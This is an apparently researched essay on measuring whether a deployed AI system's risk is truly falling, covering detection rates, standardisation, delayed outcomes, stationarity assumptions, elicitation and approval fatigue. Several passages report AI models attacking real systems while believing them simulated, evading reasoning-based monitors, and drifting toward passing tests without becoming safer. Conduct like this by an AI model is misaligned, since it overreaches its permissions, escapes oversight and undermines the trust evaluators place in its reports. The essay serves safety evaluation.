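A second detector can help when planting is impractical. Suppose the usual monitor finds 60 incidents in the later period, a second detector finds 50, and 15 are found by both. The monitor caught 15 of the second detector's 50, or 30%, so the true total is about 60 / 0.30 = 200. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations.

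Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two detectors works only if the detectors miss different incidents. If both mostly catch obvious incidents, the overlap might be 25 instead of 15, and the estimated total would be 120. An evaluator who had correctly estimated 200 for the earlier period would then report a 40% fall when the true number had not changed.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitors show how different detectors could miss the same attack. A new monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works would have missed the PyPI attack, because that reasoning led it to treat the whole environment as simulated. Another detector that reads the same reasoning might well make the same mistake, but network logs would show a connection to the real internet regardless of what the model wrote.

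Outside reviewers could also serve as a second detector. In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. An early version of that model had already carried out the January breach, which Anthropic did not discover until August.

### Holding the mix of uses fixed

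Even a complete count can mislead if the mix of uses changes. Suppose a system has two uses, one failing 10 times in 100,000 sessions and the other failing once. If the riskier use shrinks from 50% of sessions to 20%, the crude rate (all failures divided by all sessions) drops from 5.5 to 2.8 per 100,000, although neither use has become safer.

Standardisation removes the effect of the mix. The evaluator picks one set of shares and applies it to the failure rates from both periods:

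standardised rate = share₁ × rate₁ + share₂ × rate₂

The last column of the table shows what would happen if both uses also became 20% more dangerous.

| | Earlier period | Later period, same risks | Later period, both risks up 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000, riskier use | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Failures per 100,000, safer use | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Share of riskier use | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Crude rate | 5.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
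| Rate standardised to a 50/50 mix | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

In that column the crude rate is still 39% lower than in the earlier period, even though every user faces more risk than before. The crude rate is the right figure for budgeting for next month's incidents, provided the new mix lasts, but the standardised rate is better evidence about whether the same work has become safer.

The evaluator should define the categories before she sees the failure rates and sort both periods' sessions by the same rule. If a classifier sorts the sessions and somebody updates it between the periods, the categories change too. A use that appears only in the later period has no earlier rate to compare with, so she has to report it separately. Standardisation also can't correct for a change *within* a category, such as a shift in "coding" from bank software to hobby games.

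### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes the evaluator has every session on file but doesn't yet know which ones went wrong. A bank usually learns that a card payment was fraudulent days or weeks later, when the customer complains. In the meantime, companies often monitor proxies, such as whether the incoming payments or the model's scores have changed.

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested how far proxies can replace outcomes. He introduced artificial changes into about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxies detected the change in every monitoring window when the transactions looked different, but never when fraudsters' behaviour changed and the transactions looked the same. This was unavoidable, because a method that uses only the inputs cannot detect a change that doesn't affect them.

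The proxies can also miss a large fall in risk. For example, a vendor's patch may make attacks less harmful without changing the requests or the model's answers.

Proxies can also indicate an improvement where there is none. One common method estimates a model's accuracy from its own confidence scores, but Solozobov notes that it typically overestimates performance when the link between inputs and outcomes changes. Proxies are useful for deciding when to look more closely, but we can't claim that risk has fallen until the outcomes are known. In payment systems, according to Solozobov, companies commonly observe fraud models for 120 days or more.

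Solozobov also scored how adequate the available evidence was at each point, combining its completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness. By day 60 the score was 0.418 with no change in the data and 0.242 with an invisible change. The exact values depend on how he built the score, and the study is one researcher's preprint with simulated delays.

### When people act on a prediction

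When people act to prevent a harm, they may never learn whether it would have happened. If a hospital's model warns that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, doctors may give antibiotics, and nobody will find out whether the patient would have developed it without them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, by Salako and Muhammad (2026), describes the same difficulty with cars, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake.

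Judging the model only on patients who received no extra treatment can create a false decline in its error rate. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Without treatment, 30% of the flagged patients and 1% of the others would become ill. The model is then wrong about 700 flagged patients and 90 unflagged ones, an error rate of 7.9%. Later, doctors come to trust the model and treat 80% of the flagged patients. Among the 9,200 patients left untreated, it is wrong about 140 flagged patients and 90 unflagged ones, or 2.5%. Its error rate seems to have fallen by about two thirds because excluding the treated patients removed most of the difficult cases from the data.

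Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, recommend judging the model separately at each level of predicted risk. In the example, 70% of the untreated flagged patients stay well both before and after, so the false decline disappears. Feng and colleagues prove that this approach is valid if, among patients with the same score, doctors don't selectively treat those who would have done worse. It is also valid if doctors do select this way but the resulting bias stays constant over time. Neither condition holds if doctors get better at spotting the sickest patients within a score level.

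They tested their method in simulations with low, medium and high levels of trust, in which the model's predictions became less accurate partway through. Higher trust generally delayed the alarm, because doctors treated more of the patients whose outcomes would have revealed the problem. The usual alternative, giving extra weight to the rare untreated high-risk patients, never detected the change at high trust, even though the researchers supplied the correct weights.

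They also applied it to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients. They trained the model on data up to May 2019, froze it and began monitoring that December. The alarm came in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many people's health. The method detected that the frozen model's predictions had become less reliable, but could not identify which of these changes was responsible.

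Evaluators need the same care with an AI system that warns people about dangers. If a security assistant flags weak servers and staff fix them, an evaluator who counts only later break-ins is measuring the staff's work as well as the assistant's.

### What a coarse log leaves out

Logs often record the number of failures but not their type. Salako and Muhammad used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much this matters for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. They compared an assessor who knows the type of each failure with one who knows only the total. The study is mathematical, and its figures are illustrative rather than drawn from real cars.

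With no failures, both assessors needed the same number of clean decisions despite the missing detail, but a single failure made their numbers differ. In one scenario, the monitor fails after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs about 10 trillion more to regain 95% confidence, while the assessor with the coarse log calculates that about a thousandth as many are enough.

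The coarse log gives the more optimistic answer because it omits the detail that would show how surprising the failure was. Good monitors may almost never miss a danger, and nearly all of their few errors may be false alarms. A missed danger would then be strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one, but an entry marked only "failure" could be a false alarm. If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors *never* fail in a particular way, no amount of clean operation after such a failure will restore her confidence.

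A method designed to be pessimistic can still give an optimistic result when its data lack detail. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the worst. Two unlabelled failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. Similarly, a chatbot's log should distinguish harmful answers from needless refusals.

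### Checking that nobody changed the system

A real fall in risk is unaided only if nobody changed the system, so the evaluator needs a dated record of every part that affects risk. She can check whether the model has changed by comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change whenever the file does. The record should also include the system prompt, the settings, the list of tools, and each filter's rules and thresholds. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on AI systems that handle personal data, recommends version control so that staff can trace changes and restore an earlier version.

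The evaluator needs daily counts of blocked requests and new bans, as well as the rules for filters and bans. If a filter's recorded rules stay the same but it suddenly blocks three times as many requests, either users have changed or the record is wrong. Bans accumulate, so the evaluator also needs the total number of banned accounts.

An evaluator should test the important settings instead of just reading them, because written records describe what people believe they have set up. Anthropic and its testing partner, for example, both believed that the test machines were offline. Trying to open an outside website from one of those machines would have shown that they weren't.

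Anthropic's response also shows that many things can change at once after an incident. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes further changes over the following month, and the company later listed closer monitoring, hardened test environments and stricter requirements for partners. A drop in recorded breaches that autumn would not be evidence of unaided decline, because less exposure and new safeguards would both be likely reasons for it. The closer monitoring would push the count up.

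An outside evaluator who reaches a model only through an online interface can't inspect its files, and the provider might replace the model without telling anyone. To test for this, she sends the same prompts many times on two dates and compares how often each answer occurs. A difference between single replies could be due to chance, because most language models choose their words partly at random.

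For example, she might ask for the name of a colour 500 times on each date, with fresh conversations and identical settings. If "blue" is 60% of the answers on the first date and 50% on the second, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about once in 700 tries. For longer answers, she can use a permutation test. She calculates how different the two sets of answers are, then pools them, splits the pool at random thousands of times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large. If she repeats the check every week, she has to correct for the repeated testing, as with any trend test.

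A positive result means that something has changed, which could be the model, a hidden instruction or the way the provider's computers run it. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a provider could train a model to refuse one kind of hacking request without changing its choice of colours. The prompts should therefore include requests close to the harm in question. Small changes in rare behaviour take many answers to detect. If the model's rate of complying with such requests falls from 2% to 1%, an 80% chance of detecting the fall requires roughly 1,900 answers on each date.

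### What an archived copy can show

An evaluator can check whether the measurement has stayed constant by repeating an old test on an archived copy of the model. Because the weights are exactly the same, the result should differ only by random variation, so this test can't show a decline in risk. If 20% of 1,000 attacks succeeded last year, a repeat should rarely differ by more than about 3.5 percentage points. A drop to 12% would mean that something in the test has changed, perhaps the grading software or a tool the model relies on.

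Testing with new attacks instead shows whether the model has become easier to misuse even though its weights are the same. This would be the case if the jailbreaks known at launch still succeeded 4% of the time on the archived copy, while those published this month succeeded 11% of the time.

A low success rate would prove much less. If this month's jailbreaks succeed only 2% of the time, they may have been designed for newer models, and attackers can still use older jailbreaks. As long as the system and its safeguards are fixed, the success rate of the best known attack can't fall. Testing with new attacks can therefore disprove a claim that the model has become harder to misuse, but can't prove it. To check whether changes outside the model have reduced the risk, the evaluator can run the copy against current software, as described earlier.

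Developers can also use archived models to check whether a single good outcome was luck. In its July report, Anthropic said that only the newest of the three models had stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. The company wrote that this was consistent with newer models behaving better, but that it would need more testing to be confident. It later restarted that model from points in the original transcript. The model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

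Anthropic also built a simulated version of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5, the model that had carried out the real attack, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These models were trained differently, so the lower rate doesn't mean that Mythos 5 has become safer. Before acting harmfully, the newer models also wrote that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

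### What European law supplies

The EU AI Act will give evaluators some of this information. Article 72 requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. Article 73 requires these providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

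The general reporting deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with 10 days for a death and 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the deadline is counted from when the provider becomes aware, a report can be on time even if the incident happened six months earlier.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice asks them to include the start and end dates of each incident, or their best estimates. These dates would let an evaluator measure the delay.

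Serious-incident reports alone are a poor basis for estimating a trend. They leave out minor failures and near misses, which are usually the only events common enough to count. Neither Article 72 nor Article 73 requires the number of sessions, so an evaluator who wants to calculate a rate has to get that number from the provider. Reports may also become more frequent in the first years simply because companies are learning what they have to report.

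The Act also requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short to verify a decline. Anthropic discovered its January breach in August, when a company that deleted logs after six months would no longer have had the records from January.

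## What must stay constant for the past to predict the future?

Even a complete and accurate log covers only the past. To predict next month's incidents from it, an evaluator has to assume that some things will stay the same. If she claims that risk is falling without retraining or intervention, she can't assume a constant failure probability, so she has to say what stays constant instead.

### Four conditions, from strict to loose

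The strictest common condition is that outcomes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Under this condition, if each session fails with probability *p*, a particular record of *n* sessions with *s* failures has probability pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

Exchangeability is slightly looser. It requires every reordering of a record to be as probable as the original, so only the number of failures matters. Suppose an operator installs one of two versions of an assistant at random, one failing in 1% of sessions and the other in 9%. An evaluator who doesn't know which version she has should put the chance of failure in the first session at 5%. If that session fails, she should raise her estimate for the next one to 8.2%, because she probably has the worse version. The outcomes are therefore exchangeable for her but not independent.

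Stationarity requires any sequence of outcomes to be as likely in one run of sessions as in any later run of the same length, but it allows the order of outcomes to matter. Suppose 1% of sessions fail, and half of all failures are immediately followed by another. Then "failure, failure, clean" is about 100 times as likely as "failure, clean, failure", although each contains two failures. If these probabilities are the same in June as in January, the process is stationary but not exchangeable.

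The loosest condition is identical distribution, which requires only that each session, considered alone, has the same chance of failing. If that chance stays at 1% from January to June, but failures go from being scattered to coming in bursts, the system meets this condition but isn't stationary.

Each of these conditions implies the ones after it. If a system's failure probability has fallen, its outcomes are not identically distributed, so they can't be stationary, exchangeable or i.i.d. either. The outcomes can still be independent, because sessions with failure probabilities of 2%, then 1.9%, then 1.8% may have no influence on each other.

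### The same kind of trial, from the same mix of use

All four conditions describe a series of trials, so the evaluator has to define a trial. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, requires a known starting state, an input that triggers the software, and an outcome that counts as success or failure. His example is a program whose internal counter can't go above 255. If nobody resets the counter between runs, one run will eventually start at 255 and fail, so the chance of failure depends on how many runs came before. An emergency shutdown device for a nuclear reactor can avoid this by clearing its memory after each use.

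Future inputs must also come in the same mix as past inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the two mixes be identical, not merely similar. In some critical software, a special combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, and the software stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating history will usually leave out this mode. If a new customer's equipment happens to send that combination occasionally, the software will occasionally fail, even if the old and new inputs match in every other respect.

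The evaluator may not know what the inputs are. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

Some engineers conclude that statistics of this sort don't suit software at all. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that always crashes on 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then crashed the next day. Ladkin replies that the date is one of the program's inputs, and that statistical models usually can't justify confidence about an input the software has never received. His reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know what inputs are still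 to come. Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone could show that the future inputs to something as complicated as an operating system will match its past ones.

### What each method assumes

Methods for judging risk differ a lot in how much must stay constant, but all of them need a consistent unit of exposure and a detection rate that is either constant or measured.

| Method | What it assumes about the outcomes | What it gives if the risk is falling |
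|---|---|---|
| Laplace test | Independent incidents | Evidence of the fall, since a constant rate is the hypothesis under test |
| Power-law forecast | Independent incidents, and a curve that keeps its shape | A forecast that is good for as long as the curve holds |
| Comparison of two periods | Independent sessions, with the same mix of use in both | Evidence of a past fall only |
| Rule of three | Independent sessions with one failure probability | A limit on the average risk over the record |
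| Confidence horizon | The same, including the sessions still to come | A cautious answer, provided that the risk never rises |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | One failure probability, usually independence, and justified prior beliefs | No guarantee without a further belief linking old conditions to new |
| Betting-based confidence sequence for a fixed risk | One failure probability throughout | An interval that may exclude the current risk |
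| Confidence sequence for a drifting risk | Independent sessions | Limits on the average risk so far |
| Error threshold set on old cases | Old and new cases are exchangeable | A threshold without its promised error rate |

The rule of three works under looser conditions than the table lists. For a given average failure probability, a record with no failures is most likely when every session has the same probability. If the probabilities vary, such a record is even stronger evidence against a high average, so 3/n remains a valid 95% upper limit on that average. If the risk has never risen, today's risk is no higher than the average, so 3/n is also a valid limit on today's risk.

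If a system's risk is falling, estimates from old data overstate its current risk, so using them is safe. But the evaluator has to justify the belief that the risk never rose, which she can't do with a clean record.

### A changing risk can follow a constant rule

An evaluator can claim that risk is falling and still forecast it, provided she specifies what stays constant. For example, if a failure probability falls by 20% every month, she can use that constant rate of decline to forecast later probabilities.

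Showing that the risk has fallen requires the exposure measure and the detection rate to have stayed constant, or to have changed by amounts that can be corrected for. Predicting that it will keep falling also requires the rule governing the decline to stay the same, and past incidents may support several such rules equally well.

In the following invented example, a system has the same number of sessions every month. One rule is that incidents fall by 20% a month. The other is that 30 incidents a month never go away, while the remaining 70 fall by 30% a month. For month *m*, the expected numbers are

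100 × 0.8ᵐ⁻¹ and 30 + 70 × 0.7ᵐ⁻¹

| Month | Constant 20% fall | Fall to a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 79 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 51 | 54 |
| 8 | 21 | 36 |
| 12 | 9 | 31 |
| 24 | Under 1 | 30 |

After four months, nobody could tell from the counts which rule was right. Chance typically moves a monthly count of about 50 by 7 in either direction, and the two rules' predictions differ by only 3. But over the second year, the first rule predicts 32 incidents in total and the second predicts 363. If a regulator will permit wider release once there are fewer than 20 incidents a month, it would do so in month 9 if the first rule holds, but never if the second does.

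Waiting until month 8 would probably show whether the risk plateaus, but the evaluator may be able to tell sooner by looking at why it is falling. Suppose it is falling because people are installing a vendor's patches, and the plateau would come from machines that nobody updates. She can sort the first four months' incidents by whether the machine was on a regular update schedule. If incidents stay at about 30 a month on the machines without a schedule while falling on the others, she has good evidence by month 4 that the risk will plateau.

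She can also fit a rule to the early months and check its predictions against later ones. If they match, she knows the rule has held so far, which is useful, but the risk could still plateau next month.

A forecast must also predict a suitable quantity. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a single failure probability makes sense only if the process is stationary. When the probability changes over time, they recommend stating the chance of operating without failure over a future period. If 1 in 500 incidents in the example is severe, the chance of a second year without a severe incident is about 94% under the constant fall and 48% under the plateau.

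### How far can an evaluator relax the conditions?

Describing past risk does not require the failure probability to stay constant. For use after release, Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend confidence sequences called empirical-Bernstein bounds, which allow the probability to drift but bound only the average risk so far.

If only the mix of inputs has changed, she can reweight the old cases, much as standardisation does when comparing two periods. Statisticians call such a change covariate shift: some inputs become more or less common, but each input leads to failure as often as before. Each old case gets the weight

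weight = share of this input in new use / share of this input in old use

Suppose 90% of past sessions were summaries, which failed 1 time in 1,000, and 10% were coding tasks, which failed 1 time in 100. The overall failure rate was 0.19%. If new sessions are split evenly between the two, each old summary gets a weight of 0.56 and each old coding task a weight of 5, which gives a forecast of 0.55%. The forecast is less precise than the number of old sessions suggests, because it depends heavily on the small group of coding tasks.

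Reweighting fails if the new use includes something that the old use didn't, because the old share is zero and the weight is therefore infinite. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the usual statistical guarantees become empty in this case. They also warn that the covariate-shift assumption is unverifiable and often unrealistic. An alternative assumption, label shift, is that outcomes become more or less common while the cases leading to each outcome look the same as before. A mutating virus would violate this assumption.

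Reweighting old data can't account for most declines in risk that happen without retraining or intervention. When a patch makes a request less dangerous, the same input leads to harm less often, which violates the covariate-shift assumption that reweighting requires. The old record can still be useful if the evaluator has reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example of an unchanged self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will drive there in summer. Bad combinations of weather, light and traffic make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so an assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. She is also 80% confident, for each season, that it fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000. She wants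 to show that it fails in fewer than 1 summer scenario in 1,000.

The paper puts her worst-case confidence at 84.4% after 200 clean summer scenarios and none from winter. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, which the paper equates to adding about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse.

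The numbers are illustrative and may be slightly too optimistic, and the paper omits the proof. Before any winter driving, the 80% belief and 200 clean summer scenarios are enough to calculate the worst case, which is about 83%, not 84.4%. The paper's exact weighting of summer against winter evidence is less reliable than the general lesson that evidence from before a change deserves some weight, but much less than evidence from after it.

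An evaluator could use this method to judge whether a system's current risk is acceptable after its surroundings have improved. She can't use it to prove the improvement, because she has to assume that conditions are no worse.

### When a clean record goes on for too long

Most conservative calculations assume independence. Salako and Zhao found that if the assessor has a small doubt about that assumption, a long record without failures can eventually *lower* her confidence.

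They use a simple description of dependence called the Klotz model, which they had brought into conservative inference in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). It has two parameters. One is the overall failure probability *x*, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals *x*, the outcomes are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster. The chance of *n* clean demands in a row is

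(1 − x) × (1 − x(1 − λ)/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ is 1, the second factor is 1, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − x, however long the record is. In such a system, either every demand succeeds or every demand fails.

In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000. Suppose she also gives a 1% chance to clustering. Her worst-case confidence after *n* clean demands is then, very nearly,

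0.75G / (0.75G + 0.24B + 0.01)

Here *G* is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, the chance that a good system handles all *n* demands without failing. *B* is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, the same chance for a system that is barely too risky and has independent outcomes. The final 0.01 represents a system that is barely too risky but whose outcomes are all the same.

| Clean demands | Confidence if she is sure of independence | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
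|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 79% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% |

At first, the clean record is evidence mainly against the risky system with independent outcomes, so confidence rises. But by 500,000 demands, even a good system that fails 1 time in 100,000 would almost certainly have failed at least once. A clean record is now unlikely under the hopeful explanation, but no less likely than before under the pessimistic one.

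Salako and Zhao list ordinary faults in an assessment that would look the same as perfectly linked outcomes, which few people would believe a real system has. The test cases may all be easy, the program that generates them may never produce a difficult one, or the software that checks the results may miss failures. An assessor who expected about five failures in half a million demands and sees none should check for these faults.

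In another calculation, an assessor who sees 100,000 demands without a failure and assumes that demands are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor starts with only a 0.35% doubt about independence, that limit rises to 1 in 10.

Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the system might have no faults, since a fault-free system can produce a clean record of any length. If the 75% belief in the table were a belief that the system had no faults, her confidence would level off at about 98.7%. More testing couldn't raise it, because a fault-free system and a broken failure detector produce the same record.

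A few failures can help. If a record contains both failures and successes, the outcomes can't all be the same, and confidence can eventually approach certainty, although this may take a very large number of further demands without failure. The recorded failures also show that the detector works at least some of the time. Planting test incidents is a safer way to learn that, and comparing the test cases with real use can show whether they are too easy.

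If the assessor's belief in clustering is at least as strong as her belief in the system's reliability, and the few failures are isolated, her worst-case confidence stays at zero. Salako and Zhao advise gathering stronger evidence before such a test begins. They also caution that their model assumes a constant failure probability, so it relaxes the assumption of independence but not of stationarity.

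### A working rule from industrial safety

Engineers face similar questions when they reuse old equipment in a safety system. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets them argue that a component is "proven in use". According to the certification company Cristal Standards (2026), the component needs a stable, documented operating history with no significant design changes, and its past operating environment must match the new one. Any field failures must have been recorded, classified and investigated.

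For an evaluator, these reduce to three questions. Is it still the same item? Is the use comparable? Would anyone have recorded the failures?

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". A user's evidence must include the device's hours in use, the revision history of its built-in software, and a formal data system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. According to the automation company Omron, the user also needs analysis and testing if the earlier conditions differed in any way.

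IEC (2016), a technical specification from the standard's publisher, limits the argument for existing software to safety functions at the lowest two of four safety levels. For equipment in continuous operation, the second level allows at most 1 dangerous failure in a million hours, and the fourth allows 1 in 100 million. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 million failure-free hours for the second level and 300 million for the fourth.

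Some specialists considered even these conditions too loose. Ladkin (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, reports that a German committee had drafted stricter ones. The committee wanted to ensure that future use has the same relevant statistical properties as the recorded past use, and that the record is truthful.

A company that builds a product on another company's hosted AI model will find all three questions hard to answer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider can update the model without notice, so it may not be the same item. A maker of safety valves can hand over a revision history, but the customer of a hosted model may have only a product name, which stays the same when the model changes.

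Comparable use is hard to show because the model's behaviour depends on the prompts, documents, tools and working practices around it. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess a model's safety separately from that context. A provider's record of ten million clean sessions with other customers may therefore be weak evidence of how safely the same model will behave at a company that connects it to its payment system.

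Failures are hard to report because many tasks have no agreed correct answer to check against. People usually notice when a valve fails to open, but a misleading summary of a contract may go unnoticed for years. The information is also split between the provider, which can see many of the model's answers but not what happened afterwards, and the customer, which can see the consequences only in its own business.

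The customer can make past sessions a better guide to future ones by paying for a dated version that the provider promises not to alter, restricting it to one well-defined task, and checking a random sample of results by hand. If the provider withdraws that version, the customer has to either start a new record or justify believing that the replacement is no worse and give the old sessions much less weight.

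## When do these assumptions fail for AI systems?

A customer using a dated version of a model can rely on its weights staying the same, but much else can change. Users may find better prompts, the system may collect notes and tools, its supervisors may stop reading carefully, and attackers may share a trick that works. The risk can then rise while the incident record stays flat or improves. The record can also be weaker evidence than its size suggests. The system may behave differently under test, the results of thousands of runs may share one cause, or most of the expected harm may come from events that haven't happened yet.

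### Users get more out of the same weights

Elicitation means drawing capabilities out of a fixed model with prompts, tools or surrounding software. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with 8 hours on an H100 chip, computing time that costs less than $36. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an openly downloadable model, and was tested on 36 security puzzles from a high-school competition. It solved 58% of them on a single try.

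The study tested five ways to improve the agent. The attacker can let the agent attempt each puzzle many times or give it more steps per attempt. The model can rewrite its own instructions after a failure or redesign its workflow for planning and using tools. The attacker can also fine-tune the model on its own successful runs, which is the only one of the five methods that changes the weights. Rewriting the instructions worked best, raising the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to at least 81%.

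Much of this comes from having more tries. If one try works 20% of the time and the tries are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time. More tries help an attacker who can practise on their own copy of a program much more than one facing a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords.

The puzzles were easy and the model was small, so the 40% figure may not carry over to a current system. The direction of the bias probably does, because people keep learning how to use a model while an evaluator may keep using the test she wrote at launch. Suppose vendors' patches cut an agent's success rate from 58% to 41% when she runs it with last year's prompts. If attackers have meanwhile found prompts that are 40% more effective, they succeed 57% of the time, almost as often as before, even though her test shows a large fall in risk.

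She can detect this by also running the test with the best methods known that month, on a stated budget. She needs that result to claim that risk has fallen. Wei and colleagues advise raising the number of tries and steps until the success rate levels off, since an evaluator who stops earlier will underestimate what the agent can do.

### Tools, memory and learning

Testing before release is useful because users get the same model that the evaluators tested. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), this stops being true if a model keeps learning from its users. The essay distinguishes this learning, which changes the model's weights, from memory, where a chatbot looks up stored information such as a user's name. Harmful stored information can be deleted, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove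 a harmful pattern from the weights.

The essay imagines a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, which is often true. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to refuse less. The safety tests run before its release measured a model that behaved differently. Complaints might well fall over the same months because users are getting what they ask for, so a monitor that counted complaints would show an improvement.

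This is a thought experiment, and according to the essay, such learning has not reached the leading models at scale. Even if a system did learn this way, it couldn't support a claim that its risk is falling unaided, because learning counts as retraining. Memory and tools are a more immediate problem because they can change a system's behavior without changing its weights, so a check of the weights would not detect the change.

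Suppose an assistant with an empty memory sends a payment to the wrong account in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. For long-standing customers, whose stored notes include old account numbers, it does so in 5 of every 10,000. When long-standing customers account for 10% of sessions, the overall rate is 1.4 in 10,000. When they account for 60%, it is 3.4 in 10,000. An evaluator who tests a fresh installation every month will get 1 in 10,000 each time.

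To find the difference, she can test duplicates of real customers' systems, with their permission, including their stored notes and connected tools. Comparing these with a fresh installation shows how much the accumulated material matters. For models that keep learning after deployment, the Oxford essay suggests logging what a model has learned and limiting how far it may drift before someone evaluates it again. It also warns that the model could learn from constant testing and get better at passing tests without getting safer.

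### People stop checking

Many AI agents ask a person for approval before they act, and this works only if the person reads the request. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, its programming agent. After enough harmless requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic reports an experiment on this in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, but the testers didn't know that. Only 13.6% of them refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

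A decline like that can look like an improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous commands every month. If people catch 17% of them, the log shows 170 near misses, and the other 830 commands run. If people later catch only 5%, the log shows 50 near misses, and 950 commands run. Near misses have fallen by 71%, while the number of dangerous commands that run has risen by 14%. The agent would pass a release gate that required fewer near misses.

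The size of the effect is uncertain. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also making an automated checker the default at the time, so it had a reason to publish results that made manual approval look poor. The experiment measured fatigue within one session and didn't test whether months without a problem make people less careful.

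Anthropic's usage figures from February 2026 are relevant to that longer period but ambiguous. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. By about 750 sessions, that share rises above 40%, according to Blockchain News, which covered the same research. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

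There are other explanations. Claude Code's default setting at the time required approval for each action, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reproduced by The Greek Courier, suggests that some users were adjusting the product to their preferences. Selection may also contribute. People who have used an agent 750 times chose to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

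To measure supervision directly, an operator could plant harmless test requests in real work, with users' consent, and track how often the same people catch them over time. The operator also has to record changes to the approval system. Anthropic turned on its automated checker by default for several subscription plans from 14 August 2026. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate didn't drop in longer sessions. If Claude Code causes less harm that autumn than in the summer, the checker is one likely reason.

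### Attackers adapt and share what works

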